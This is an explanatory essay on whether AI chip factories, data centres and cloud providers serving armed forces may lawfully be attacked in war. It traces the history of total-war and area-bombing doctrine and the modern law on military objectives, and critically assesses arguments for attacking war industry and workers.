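# Attacking AI Compute Suppliers in War: Factories, Data Centres and the Total-War Argument

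## AI compute suppliers and the rules on what may be attacked

"Compute" means the computing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and also the chips and buildings that supply it. A compute supplier is a firm that makes AI chips, or that owns or runs the data centres that house them. These firms mostly serve civilians, but armed forces have become large customers too, and in March 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. In the last century, governments faced a similar question about whether steelworks and aircraft plants could be attacked. In a total war, a state mobilises its whole economy and population, and treats the enemy's economy and population as part of the enemy's war effort. On that view, factories and their workers are fair targets. Whether the view also applies to data centres and chip factories depends on law, morality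 and whether such attacks work. The answers can differ, since a lawful attack may achieve nothing and an attack that shortens a war may still be wrong.

### From chip design to cloud customer

Five companies design the chips that provide the large majority of the world's AI computing power, according to *AI Chip Sales* by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the total, with Google's and Amazon's making up much of the rest. The other two companies are AMD and the Chinese firm Huawei. Google and Amazon have built chips mainly for their own data centres, while Nvidia and AMD sell to outside customers. Designing chips requires offices, software and engineers, but not the heavy plant needed to manufacture them.

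A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon have no fabs for their AI chips and hire a foundry, a fab that makes chips to other firms' designs. That foundry is usually TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, whose most advanced plants are in Taiwan. Counterpoint Research put TSMC's share of the foundry market at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, against 6% for South Korea's Samsung and 5% for China's SMIC. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) put TSMC's share at 72.5% in the second quarter, within a point of Counterpoint's figure for that quarter.

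Those shares cover chips of every kind, including cheap ones made on old equipment. Current AI chips need the finer processes that the industry labels 3 to 5 nanometres, and Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of world production at those processes. In 2025 the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of the advanced logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. The rest went into phones and other products. AI's share has probably grown since, because TrendForce attributes TSMC's fully booked 3, 4 and 5 nanometre lines in the second quarter of 2026 to demand for AI server chips.

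A logic die needs fast access to data, so manufacturers place it beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory and join the parts on a common base. TSMC's version of this step, called CoWoS, is the standard form of advanced packaging for AI chips. The same four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, and Epoch AI concluded that packaging and memory limited chip output that year more than the fabs did. TSMC increased its output from roughly 13,000 to 16,000 packaged wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 65,000 and 75,000 two years later. Nvidia has booked over half of the capacity for 2026 and 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27*, while other packagers such as ASE and Amkor are adding lines of their own. A fab makes the logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships,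 and packaging follows about eight weeks later, so a fab stoppage would affect deliveries about four months later.

Finished chips go into data centres, buildings full of networked servers with their own power supply and cooling. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reported that Google alone had about a quarter. All Chinese companies together had just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad.

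The last link is the cloud customer, who rents computing power. Cloud companies rent to governments, banks, shops and AI developers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, although at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips and Anthropic about 1.2 million. They rent from companies including Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. So one company may own a server, a second may run its AI model there, and a third party, perhaps a defence ministry, may use the model.

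One company makes nearly all the important AI chips, in a small number of plants. Data centre ownership is also concentrated in a few companies, but the buildings are spread across dozens of countries.

### Cloud regions and the military customer

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, for example, spreads its data centres across regions, which it divides into availability zones. AWS's *Regions and Availability Zones* counted 123 zones in 39 regions, with at least three in each region. An availability zone is one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network links. Zones in a region are many kilometres apart, but never more than about 100, because distance slows the traffic between them. At that range a customer can use synchronous replication, in which the system writes each change in two places before treating it as complete. If one zone fails, the other has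 an up-to-date copy and can take over.

Separating data centres into zones protects against accidents. AWS's *Availability Zones* lists the events that should never disable two zones at once: failures of mains power or water, cut fibre, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods. But an enemy chooses its targets, and one that knows the addresses can hit several zones on the same night. Customers can guard against that by keeping a copy in another region, perhaps on another continent, but they have to arrange it themselves, and some governments restrict where their data may go.

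Armed forces buy these services much as companies do. The largest American example is the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), a contract the Defense Department awarded in December 2022 to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Lopez (2022) described it in *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability*, an article for the department's own news service. The contract fixes the terms and offers commercial prices or better, and military units order directly from any of the four firms. It covers unclassified, secret and top secret work, and extends to what the military calls the tactical edge, meaning equipment on a ship or at a remote outpost.

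The contract has a ceiling of $9 billion, and orders had passed $3.9 billion when Perez reported on it for the trade site MeriTalk. Some of the orders are plainly for military work. OrangeSlices AI's *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026) records an order of about $398 million for two and a half years of cloud services, on servers outside the agency's own site, for the agency that develops American missile defences. Amazon was the only bidder. In September 2026 the Pentagon invited bids for a successor to JWCC with a ten-year ordering period and a ceiling of $21.6 billion. The successor is open to US hyperscale cloud providers, and its aims include AI and advanced data analysis (Edwards, *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ*, 2026).

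Besides using cloud companies, the American military still runs ten data centres of its own in the United States and overseas through its information systems agency, Perez noted. American rules require contractors to store the military's data inside the United States unless it sits on Pentagon premises or an authorised official approves another place, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis published in March 2026. An enemy can learn from public records that Amazon serves the Pentagon, but almost nothing about what happens in any one building.

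### The law of armed conflict

Two separate bodies of law apply to war. One, chiefly the United Nations Charter, governs whether a state may use force at all. The other, the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the fighting is done. It binds the aggressor and the victim equally, so a state that started an illegal war can still carry out a lawful strike, and a state defending itself can commit a war crime. If the rules were looser for the side with the better cause, each side would claim the looser rules. Iran fired on Gulf states after the United States and Israel attacked it on 28 February 2026, and people disagree about who was in the right. That dispute has no bearing on whether a particular data centre was a lawful target, a point emphasised in the March analysis in Just Security.

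The basic rule, called distinction, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. States wrote it into Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The treaty defines a civilian object as anything that is not a military objective, so every object is one or the other. "Dual-use", the common label for things that serve both soldiers and civilians, is not a separate legal category. Being "critical" or "essential" does not improve a building's legal status either, as Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* points out. The same article explains that an attacker must assess each object separately and cannot declare an entire industry or system a military objective, which matters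 a great deal for networks.

Everything then depends on the definition of a military objective, in Article 52(2) of the Protocol. It has two parts, and an object must satisfy both:

- Through its "nature, location, purpose or use", the object must "make an effective contribution to ...".
- Destroying, capturing or disabling it, wholly or partly, must be something that, "in the circumstances ruling at the time, offers a definite military advantage".

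"Nature" covers things that are military in themselves, such as warplanes and air-defence systems. "Location" might cover a bridge whose loss would cut off the enemy's supplies. For ordinary buildings, the relevant criteria are "use", meaning what the object does now, and "purpose", meaning its intended future use. An attacker who relies on the purpose test needs reliable evidence that the enemy will put the object to military use, not merely that it could.

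The second part requires the object to be judged as it stands at the time of the attack. A warehouse that held missile parts last month and holds furniture today is a civilian object again, unless there is good reason to expect the missile parts back. The advantage must also be concrete and military. On the usual reading, hurting the enemy's economy or frightening its public into suing for peace does not meet the test.

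The law is less settled on how close the link to the fighting must be. Under the US Defense Department's law of war manual, the contribution need not be "direct" or "proximate". A study group of the International Law Association, a scholarly body, called for a "proximate nexus" between the object and the fighting. Most disputes over economic targets stem from this difference.

Just Security gives the simple example of a fuel depot where some tanks hold fuel for the army and others hold fuel for civilians. Only the army's tanks are military objectives, whatever the whole site is called. The same reasoning applies to a campus with several data-centre buildings, but it is much harder to apply inside one building, where military and civilian work may share a rack.

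Attackers often do not know what a building is used for. If there is doubt about whether a normally civilian object is serving the military, the attacker must presume that it is not. CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, part of an online legal guide from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, collects states' statements on this presumption for computer networks. France and the Czech Republic apply it directly, while Germany first requires a careful assessment and applies it if substantive doubts remain. Under the American manual, commanders are to presume that an object is protected unless the available information indicates that it is a military objective. None of these texts puts a number on how sure an attacker must be, and lawyers say the required certainty depends on the stakes, including the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong.

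Even when an object is a military objective, the rule of proportionality makes an attack on it unlawful if the civilian deaths, injuries and damage that the attacker expects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The comparison rests on what the attacker could reasonably foresee beforehand, so unexpectedly high civilian harm does not by itself make a strike unlawful. There is no agreed ratio of civilian harm to military advantage, and how to count the loss of online services is disputed.

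The rule of precautions applies to both sides. The attacker must take all feasible steps to spare civilians, which may mean using a different weapon, attacking at another time, or choosing another target that would yield the same advantage. The defender must take feasible steps to protect its own civilians from attack. For data centres, this could mean keeping military work off commercial servers altogether, as South Korea has done with a dedicated defence data centre, or at least keeping it away from servers that hold medical and banking records. Armies have considerable discretion over what counts as feasible. Israel, for example, argues that commercial clouds give it capabilities it could not get from state-owned centres.

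### Who is bound, and by what

Additional Protocol I binds only the states that have joined it. It had 175 parties in June 2025, according to the entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Russia, Ukraine and China are all parties. China is listed under *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. The United States and Iran signed in 1977 but never ratified, and Israel never signed.

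Those three states are still subject to customary law, the rules that bind every state because states generally follow them and accept them as law. Distinction, proportionality and precautions are all customary, and so is the definition of a military objective in Article 52(2), which the American manual accepts. The International Law Association's study group saw no reason to think that states outside the treaty have more latitude in applying it. The difference between treaty and custom therefore matters less for attacks on data centres or chip factories than for attacks on a few objects with extra protection, such as dams and nuclear power stations, where the treaty is stricter. The main disagreements are about what the shared words mean.

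People have taken five positions, either interpreting those words or rejecting them. Supporters of the total-war position count factories and the people who work in them as part of the enemy's armed strength. The United States defends the war-sustaining position, under which some economic activity that pays for or supports a war may lawfully be attacked. Under the present-use position, an attacker must judge each data centre by the work it is doing at the time. Supporters of the military-capacity position judge a plant by what it could supply to an army, which is a natural way to think about chip factories. Supporters of special protection would protect some of these sites more strongly than the ordinary rules do.

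## The total-war case for attacking factories and their workers

The total-war position grew out of the First World War. The armies of 1914 ran short of shells within months, and governments took charge of whole industries to supply them. Britain created a Ministry of Munitions in 1915. A German law of December 1916 made every man between 17 and 60 who was not in the forces liable for war work. "Home front" became the usual term for a warring country's civilians and industry, which were seen as contributing to the fighting.

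During the First World War, nobody was sure how the laws of war should treat war workers. Alexander (2007) argued that the idea of "the civilian" took shape during that war. In 1914 people thought of non-combatants as citizens who had either chosen to stay passive or were dangerous. After the German invasion of Belgium, Allied propaganda portrayed them as helpless victims. The ideas of the war worker and the innocent victim therefore entered the argument about bombing at the same time, and both often applied to the same people.

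### The argument from production

The argument starts from how quickly a modern army uses up supplies. The shells a gun fires this month came off a lathe some months ago, and if the lathe stops, the gun will eventually run out. On this reasoning, the lathe operator matters as much as the gunner, and an enemy who may shoot the gunner has no obvious reason to spare the operator.

Erich Ludendorff, who directed the German war effort with Paul von Hindenburg from 1916 to 1918, made the phrase "total war" famous with his book *Der totale Krieg* (1935). He held that war was now fought between whole peoples and so struck directly at the population as well as the army. He thought a state had to organise its economy, politics and citizens' minds for war, even in peacetime, and that the nation's inner unity decided the outcome. The Allies had beaten the German army in the field in 1918, but Ludendorff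 excused the defeat by claiming that the home front had failed an undefeated army, and he drew his view of national unity from that claim.

The Italian general Giulio Douhet extended the total-war argument to air power. In *The Command of the Air*, Douhet (1921) argued that trenches had kept armies away from each other's factories, and most people behind the lines had worked in comparative peace "to furnish the minority with the sinews of war". Bombers could fly over the trenches, he wrote, so all citizens would be exposed to attack and would therefore become combatants. In a 1928 essay he also argued that the soldier carrying a gun, the woman loading shells in a factory, the farmer growing wheat and the scientist in a laboratory all take part in war, so distinguishing belligerents from non-belligerents was no longer admissible.

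Two of his other arguments are harder to dismiss. He wrote that all human lives are equally valuable, yet people weep over a few women and children killed in an air raid and remain unmoved by thousands of dead soldiers, most of them robust young men. He also thought that a war can be ended with less destruction if the destruction is rapid. He estimated that half the damage of the First World War would have been enough to end it if the armies had done it in three months, and a quarter if they had done it in eight days.

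Exposure to attack is a bad reason to call someone a combatant, since it makes people targets merely because the enemy can hit them. Contributing to the war effort is a better reason, but it includes too many people. Farmers fed armies for thousands of years before bombers existed. If growing wheat makes someone a combatant, then almost everyone except small children is one, a conclusion Douhet was prepared to accept.

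J. M. Spaight, a retired Air Ministry official who wrote about the law of air warfare, tried to limit the argument to people who made or transported war material. Airminded's *J. M. Spaight* describes his books as legalistic and perhaps close to the official view, though he never spoke for the ministry. In *Bombing Vindicated* (1944), he rejected indiscriminate bombing and said that most civilians had a claim to immunity, but he called these workers "active, dangerous enemies" and "in fact warriors", whether or not they wore a uniform. In France, Professor Rolland of Nancy had already argued in 1916 that arms workers were in almost the same position as an army's auxiliary services, which an enemy could certainly attack.

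Spaight's best example was the railwaymen at the Krupp arms works in Essen. He pointed out that nobody could distinguish them from the gunmakers inside the yards, so it would be odd if their status changed once they drove the train out of the gate. He also argued that bombing arms production was essentially defensive, because it stopped weapons before anyone could use them. When a submarine torpedoed a liner in the North Atlantic, women and children might freeze to death in the lifeboats. Destroying that submarine in the shipyard would have endangered the wives and children of German shipyard workers, but Spaight did not see why their lives should count for more than the passengers'.

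The railway example shows that the factory gate is an arbitrary boundary. But Spaight's own boundary moved too, because he also counted firefighters, fire-watchers and rescue parties as warriors. On his reasoning, an enemy could aim at the people digging survivors out of a bombed house. The submarine example depends on the bombs actually stopping submarines. The Government of Canada's *The Offensive at Risk*, a chapter of the official history of the Canadian air force, describes a 1942 British inquiry under Mr Justice Singleton into whether bombing could do this. He concluded that Bomber Command, the Royal Air Force's long-range bombing arm, could not yet bomb accurately enough to damage the factories that built submarines.

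### Plant, workers and homes

Writers on total war often treated three claims as one, though each needs its own justification. The first is that an attacker may destroy the factory, and the second is that it may kill the workers at their posts. The third and most far-reaching is that it may kill workers at home, or burn down their homes, to reduce output and the population's morale.

To justify destroying a factory, an attacker only has to show that the building helps the enemy's forces. Deliberately killing its workers is justified only if they count as fighters, as Spaight said they did. A soldier is a lawful target even when asleep in barracks, so if Krupp's fitters had the status of soldiers, they would also have been lawful targets asleep at home. Spaight did not follow his idea that far, and treated deaths in workers' homes as an unintended and pitiable result of attacks on other targets.

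Bombing homes to break morale does not depend on any theory about workers, because frightening people and making them homeless would serve that purpose whatever their jobs. The factory only explains why the attacker chose that town.

Hugh Trenchard, who led the Royal Air Force (RAF) through the 1920s, combined the case for damaging factories with the case for frightening their workers. He is notorious for asserting that the moral effect of bombing outweighed the material effect by twenty to one, a ratio that Venable's book review *The Royal Flying Corps, the Western Front* calls "seemingly wrought out of thin air". In a memorandum to the other service chiefs in May 1928, Trenchard condemned the indiscriminate bombing of a city for the sole purpose of terrorising its people. He thought it an entirely different matter to terrorise munition workers into staying away from work for fear of an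 attack on their factory. The bombs would fall on the factory, but much of the benefit would come from the workers' fear. Field Marshal Sir George Milne, the head of the army, replied that in plain English this meant unrestricted warfare against the enemy's civil population.

### From the Hague rules to target areas

The claim that an attacker may destroy factories entered the law first. A 1907 Hague convention allowed warships to shell military works in an undefended port, along with workshops and plant that the enemy's forces could use. The commander normally had to give warning and was not responsible for unavoidable damage.

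During the First World War both sides bombed munitions and chemical plants, partly because they had too few aircraft to attack much else. Their bombing was inaccurate, and German airships flew so high over London to escape the guns that their bombs fell almost anywhere. *Legal Technologies*, a study of the rules that followed, reports that Allied raids killed 746 German civilians, while German raids killed at least 1,284 people in Britain and 275 in Paris. Aircrew losses also affected later bombing. Trenchard's bombing force lost 48 per cent of its crews a month in daylight raids during 1918, against 23 per cent at night, according to figures quoted in Spaight's *Volcano Island* (1943), but night crews had much more trouble finding factories.

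Jurists from six countries met at The Hague in 1922 and 1923 to draft rules for air warfare. Article 22 of their draft banned bombing to terrorise civilians. Article 24 allowed bombing only of military objectives and listed them: military forces, works and depots, transport lines used for military purposes, and factories that were "important and well-known centres" for making arms, ammunition or distinctively military supplies. If a crew could not bomb one of these without bombing the civilian population indiscriminately, it had to abstain. The draft therefore did not make a workers' district a lawful target, even if an arms factory stood in the middle of it.

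No state ratified the rules, but the U.S. Naval Institute's *Air Bombardment Regulation* (1934) called them the best thinking on the subject to date. Commentators immediately began to interpret them more narrowly. The Lieber Institute's *Conceptualizing Civilians* describes writers who accepted the distinction between civilians and combatants in theory but tried to deny protection to anyone whose paid work helped the war effort. It adds that the drafters implicitly pictured the civilian as white and European.

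British policy was at first close to the Hague text. Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, told Parliament in June 1938 that international law forbade deliberate attacks on civilians, that airmen must be able to identify their targets, and that they must take reasonable care not to hit civilians nearby. In September 1939, Britain and France announced that they would bombard only military objectives "in the narrowest sense of the word", but reserved the right to act as they saw fit if Germany did not observe the same limits. In June 1940 the head of the RAF still reminded his commanders that the intentional bombing of civilians was illegal.

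The policy changed after the German air force turned on London in September 1940. That December the RAF began to attack areas where industry or transport was concentrated, starting with Düsseldorf and Mannheim. Spaight gave the new method its fullest legal defence. He argued that crews flying at night and under fire might be sure of hitting a vital plant only by dropping a pattern of bombs over the district around it. Bombs that missed could still be effective. A December raid on Mannheim cut the main from the water tower, which hampered the firefighters and brought the railway marshalling yards to a standstill. Spaight held that such bombing was lawful if the military gain outweighed the incidental loss, and he extended the 1907 rule on unavoidable naval damage to cover it. He mentioned neither the warning in that rule nor the duty to abstain in the 1923 draft, which dealt directly with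 this situation.

He also argued from reprisal, the idea that an enemy's violations permit an otherwise unlawful response. Because Germany had bombed Warsaw, Rotterdam and London, he thought Britain was entitled to bomb indiscriminately in return, and so all the more entitled to do something less drastic.

Spaight's test was whether an attack truly aimed to destroy a war industry in the area or simply to intimidate the population. He thought British bombing passed because its effect on morale was "a kind of by-product".

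### The directives of 1942 and 1943

On 14 February 1942 the Air Ministry sent Bomber Command a directive that fails Spaight's test. The directive, as quoted in *Area bombing*, made "the morale of the enemy civil population", and of the industrial workers in particular, the primary object of Bomber Command's operations. *Area bombing* notes that before the war the British government would have considered such an instruction contrary to international law. On 15 February Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, asked his staff to make sure Bomber Command understood that the aiming points were the built-up areas, not the dockyards or aircraft factories.

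Six weeks later 234 aircraft attacked Lübeck, an old port on the Baltic. Sir Arthur Harris, the new commander, picked it because it was easy to find and poorly defended, and because its narrow streets and timbered houses would burn. The raid destroyed 1,425 buildings and severely damaged 1,976 more, over 90 per cent of them residential, according to the Government of Canada's account. It killed 312 people and left 15,000 homeless.

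On 30 March, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, the physicist Lord Cherwell (Frederick Lindemann), estimated from German raids on Britain that a ton of bombs dropped on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless. An average bomber would survive about fourteen flights and drop some 40 tons, enough to make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless. He calculated that if half the bombs from 10,000 bombers fell on 58 large German towns, most of their roughly 22 million inhabitants would lose their homes. He wrote that people seemed to mind losing their house more than losing friends or even relatives, and he had little doubt that the loss of so many homes would break the nation's spirit. The method became known as "dehousing".

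Cherwell argued that direct damage to factories was unnecessary. The doctrine began by treating workers as targets because of what they made, but in his paper it had become a plan to make a third of a nation homeless, and most of those people made no weapons.

Some of the strongest criticism came from inside the air staff, on practical grounds. Closer study of the British towns that Cherwell used as evidence found no panic, and air raids had cut output in Hull and Birmingham by no more than 5 per cent. One officer had concluded from the raids on Bristol that morale was more vulnerable than buildings, but withdrew the finding and recommended direct attacks on factories. John Slessor, an assistant chief of the air staff, complained that the directive made civilian morale the primary object, while only three of its 29 priority targets had any direct connection with the German aircraft industry.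 Portal and Harris kept the policy despite these objections.

At Casablanca on 21 January 1943, the British and American chiefs of staff directed their bombers to destroy and dislocate Germany's military, industrial and economic system, and to undermine its people's morale until their capacity for armed resistance was fatally weakened. The chiefs gave priority to submarine yards, aircraft plants, transport and oil. American crews mainly attacked particular plants by day, while Harris continued to bomb cities by night. The daylight attacks also killed many civilians. When American bombers hit the Renault works outside Paris in April 1943, they damaged nearly every important building, and Paris radio reported 300 dead and 1,000 wounded.

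### What ministers and critics said

Ministers did not publicly defend the bombing of homes. In May 1942 an MP asked whether the crews who raided Lübeck and Rostock had been told to disrupt the German war effort by destroying workers' homes. Sir Archibald Sinclair, the air minister, replied that nobody had told them to destroy houses rather than factories, and that at night it was impossible to tell the two apart. Harold Balfour, his deputy, told the Commons in March 1943 that the RAF was still bombing only military objectives. Both answers are hard to reconcile with the directive of February 1942.

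Supporters outside government spoke more frankly. In May 1942 The Spectator's *The Ethics of Bombing* defended the Rostock raids by describing the whole town, from the power station to the gas mains, as one unit for making Heinkel aircraft. It argued that skilled workers are the most important part of any productive activity, and the Heinkel workers lived there. The argument had a certain logic, but the raids destroyed 70 per cent of the old town and the Heinkel works was back to full production within three days.

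In a broadcast on 10 May 1942, Churchill told Germans they could easily escape the bombing by leaving the cities where munition work went on and watching "the home fires burning from a distance". Such a warning puts responsibility on those who stay. But wartime governments do not let arms workers simply leave, and by then Germany was also bringing in millions of foreign labourers, most of them by force. These labourers had no easy way to escape, and it makes little sense to call them part of Germany's armed strength.

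The best-known critic in Parliament was George Bell, the Anglican Bishop of Chichester. He told the House of Lords on 9 February 1944 that he accepted attacks on war industry and transport, even though they would inevitably kill civilians. But he objected to making a whole town the target, district by district, just because parts of it contained factories. That, he said, abandoned any fair balance between the means and the purpose. Lord Cranborne, answering for the government, denied that the RAF carried out pure terror raids but confirmed most of Bell's description. He said the great war industries lay in cities and could be paralysed only by bringing the whole life of those cities to a standstill, making it impossible for the workmen to carry on.

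Bell's principle was close to the one other churchmen used to defend bombing. In November 1941 the Bishop of Derby wrote to *The Times*, in a letter that Spaight admired, that civilians directly engaged in the war effort must share the risks of the troops. He also clearly distinguished attacks on war objectives from attacks "deliberately aimed at civilians as such". He was defending the RAF, but this distinction identifies fairly exactly what was wrong with the directive issued three months later, in February 1942.

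The writer Vera Brittain made a wider case in her pamphlet *Seed of Chaos* (1944), which collected reports of what the raids had done. *Adversaries of the Air Terror* (Hurst, 2025) recounts that she agreed Hitler had to be defeated but wanted limits on the extent and targets of Allied bombing. Reviewing the pamphlet in the weekly *Tribune*, George Orwell called talk of limiting or humanising war humbug, and found it distasteful to accept war while disowning its barbarous features. Like Douhet, he doubted that killing civilians was worse than killing soldiers. He wrote that a bomb at least kills a cross-section of the population, whereas a battle kills the young men a country can least do without.

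That reply is serious, but it does not establish that more people should die. Unless the bombing shortened the war, it added civilian deaths to the deaths at the front. And if all lives count equally, workers' families are no more expendable than soldiers. Spaight criticised the Bombing Restriction Committee, the campaign for which Brittain wrote, for failing to distinguish between civilians who made arms and those who did not. That criticism applies more strongly to the February directive.

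A last defence was necessity. The historian Tami Biddle, interviewed in *Morality of British area bombing*, said the British believed they were in an existential fight and had to wage it on Hitler's terms to survive and restore a moral order afterwards. That was a fair account of Britain's position in the summer of 1940, but it does much less to explain the raids of 1944, when Britain had the Soviet Union and the United States as allies.

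### What the law kept

States revised the Geneva Conventions in 1949 but left the conduct of bombing almost untouched. In 1956 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Swiss body that promotes the humanitarian treaties, published draft rules to protect civilians in war. An annex listed categories of military objective, including plants making weapons, munitions and other war material; makers of military transport and communications equipment; metallurgical, engineering and chemical works whose nature or purpose was essentially military; power plants working mainly for national defence; and centres for developing weapons. Under the draft, an object in a listed category was still not a military objective if destroying it offered no military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

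The ICRC's list went further than the Hague draft on factories, but its draft rules were stricter about people. They forbade attacks on the civilian population as such, whether to terrorise it or for any other reason. They also forbade treating an area as a single target when it contained several military objectives with homes between them. Civilians in or near a military objective had to accept the risks of an attack on it. Arms workers could therefore die in a lawful raid on their plant without themselves becoming targets.

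A Red Cross conference in New Delhi sent the draft to governments in 1957, but they did not pursue it. One obstacle was an article on weapons whose effects could spread beyond control, which would have affected nuclear weapons. The main ideas reappeared in Additional Protocol I in 1977, though states replaced the ICRC's list with the two-part test that defines a military objective.

Under that test, an attacker may still destroy some factories but has to justify each one separately. An arms plant will usually qualify as a target, even if civilians own it.

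The Protocol rejected the claim that workers are warriors. Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone outside the armed forces, and Article 51 forbids making civilians the object of attack unless, and for as long as, they take a direct part in hostilities. On the usual reading, making arms in a factory is not direct participation. Workers may still die when bombs hit the plant, but their deaths count as civilian harm in the proportionality calculation, whereas Spaight would have counted them as a military gain. The Protocol also specially protects civil defence workers, including the firefighters and rescue parties on Spaight's list.

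Bombing homes to reduce output or morale is now plainly unlawful. Article 51 bans attacks on civilians and violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among them. It also classes a bombardment as indiscriminate if it treats several "clearly separated and distinct" military objectives in a city, town or similar concentration of civilians as a single objective. This rules out the method the RAF adopted in December 1940, even when every factory in the district is a lawful target. The treaty sets no minimum distance for "clearly separated", so an attacker could still argue that a tightly packed industrial estate is a single objective.

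The Protocol also prohibits reprisals against civilians, which rules out Spaight's argument from the bombing of London, but some states have not fully accepted the prohibition. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it reserved the right to respond in kind to serious and deliberate attacks on its civilians.

For compute suppliers, the ban on merging targets matters most where data centres are spread around one city, because homes and offices often stand between the availability zones of a cloud region. An attacker with good evidence that a data centre in one zone serves the enemy's forces may have a case for attacking that building, but it cannot bomb the whole region as a single target.

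## The case for attacking whatever sustains an enemy's war

The 1977 Protocol does not specify how directly an object must contribute to the fighting, and the United States interprets this requirement more broadly than almost any other state. It holds that some economic objects are military objectives because they sustain the enemy's war, even if they supply nothing its forces use. The doctrine covers only objects, so it does not revive Spaight's claim that workers are warriors. It is still the closest modern law comes to the total-war argument, and it matters for compute because chips and cloud services earn so much money that could help fund a war.

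### Cotton, oil and cash

During the American Civil War, the Union captured or destroyed Confederate cotton. Cotton was not a weapon, but the Confederate government bought the crop, sometimes before it was grown, and pledged it as security for loans. It spent the proceeds on arms and on ships to attack American trade. After the war, a joint American and British commission heard claims from people whose property the armies had taken or destroyed. The commission upheld the destruction of the cotton, which it called "more important than arms or ships of war". *The Legality of Attacking War-Sustaining Economic Objects* (King, 2016), a study by a US Air Force major, treats the ruling as an early precedent for the American view.

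Military lawyers took up the precedent a century later. Goodman (2017), in *The Obama Administration and Targeting "War-Sustaining" Objects in Noninternational Armed Conflict*, found it in a 1976 law review article and a 1980 Air Force handbook. The US Navy's 1987 handbook reworded the Protocol's test to cover objects that contribute to an enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability", and Congress used almost the same words in a 2006 law on military trials. The Defense Department's 2015 Law of War Manual went back to the Protocol's wording, but under its commentary a contribution to war-sustaining capability is enough. The manual's examples include power stations and oil refineries.

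Goodman supports much of the doctrine but noticed a weakness in its oldest precedent, the cotton case. The commission was deciding when an army may confiscate or destroy property, not what it may attack. Soldiers who already hold a town can burn a warehouse of cotton without bombing anyone. The manual itself cites the case under the rules on seizure.

The doctrine's largest test came in the war against the Islamic State, the jihadist group that controlled much of Syria and Iraq. In the first week of strikes in Syria in 2014, American and allied aircraft hit twelve small refineries. Oil brought in nearly 40 per cent of the group's revenue, according to King. The group traded some oil for weapons and sold the rest through smugglers to pay for men and supplies. A year later the oil was still flowing, so the coalition began to attack larger refineries, pumping stations and tanker trucks. Planners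 named the campaign Operation Tidal Wave II, after the 1943 American raid on the Romanian refineries at Ploesti.

Between January and March 2016 the coalition also bombed at least six places where the group kept its money, including the Mosul branch of Iraq's central bank, and destroyed at least a billion dollars in cash. Military officials told *The New York Times* that the strikes on oil and cash had seriously damaged the group's ability to pay its fighters, as Just Security's *Is it legal to target ISIL's oil facilities and cash stockpiles?* noted. Commanders had previously avoided these targets for fear of killing civilians.

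The Islamic State was an unusually easy case. It ran its own oil business, could hardly borrow, and kept much of its wealth in banknotes. Most governments raise money in less visible ways.

### Following the money

The argument for the American view starts with money: an army without it eventually stops fighting, however good its shell factories are. An attacker is allowed to destroy a truckload of rifles on its way to the front, so it seems odd to protect the cash the buyer is about to pay for them.

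Casey Biggerstaff, an army lawyer who teaches at West Point, gives the fullest recent defence of attacking what sustains an enemy's war in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the "War-Sustaining" Debate* (2026). Biggerstaff argues that whether an attacker can "follow the money" from an object to military action is a matter of evidence. Ruling out attacks on all exports in advance would, in this view, grant exports special protection that states never gave them. Biggerstaff also argues that the more an enemy depends on one source of revenue, the more likely it is that an attacker can trace some of that revenue to the fighting. The head of Ukraine's security service says that oil extraction and refining provide about 90 per cent of Russia's defence budget. Two Baltic ports reportedly handled nearly half of Russia's exports of oil products.

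Even with figures like those, Biggerstaff thought the legality of strikes made only to cut Russia's oil revenue was too close to call on public evidence. If Ukraine hit an export terminal just because oil matters to the Russian economy, the strike was probably unlawful even on the American view. A former general counsel of the Defense Department made a similar argument about oil and cash, saying that each extra link between an object and military action generally makes the military advantage of attacking it less certain and more remote, and so less likely to count as "definite".

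American practice in 2026 fits this cautious version. When American forces bombed Kharg Island, they hit Iranian stores of naval mines and missiles but spared the oil installations, which handle about 90 per cent of Iran's oil exports. In Just Security's *Targeting Enemy Logistics*, Biggerstaff considered this choice consistent with how the United States had applied the doctrine elsewhere, but said that fear of a global oil shock might also explain it.

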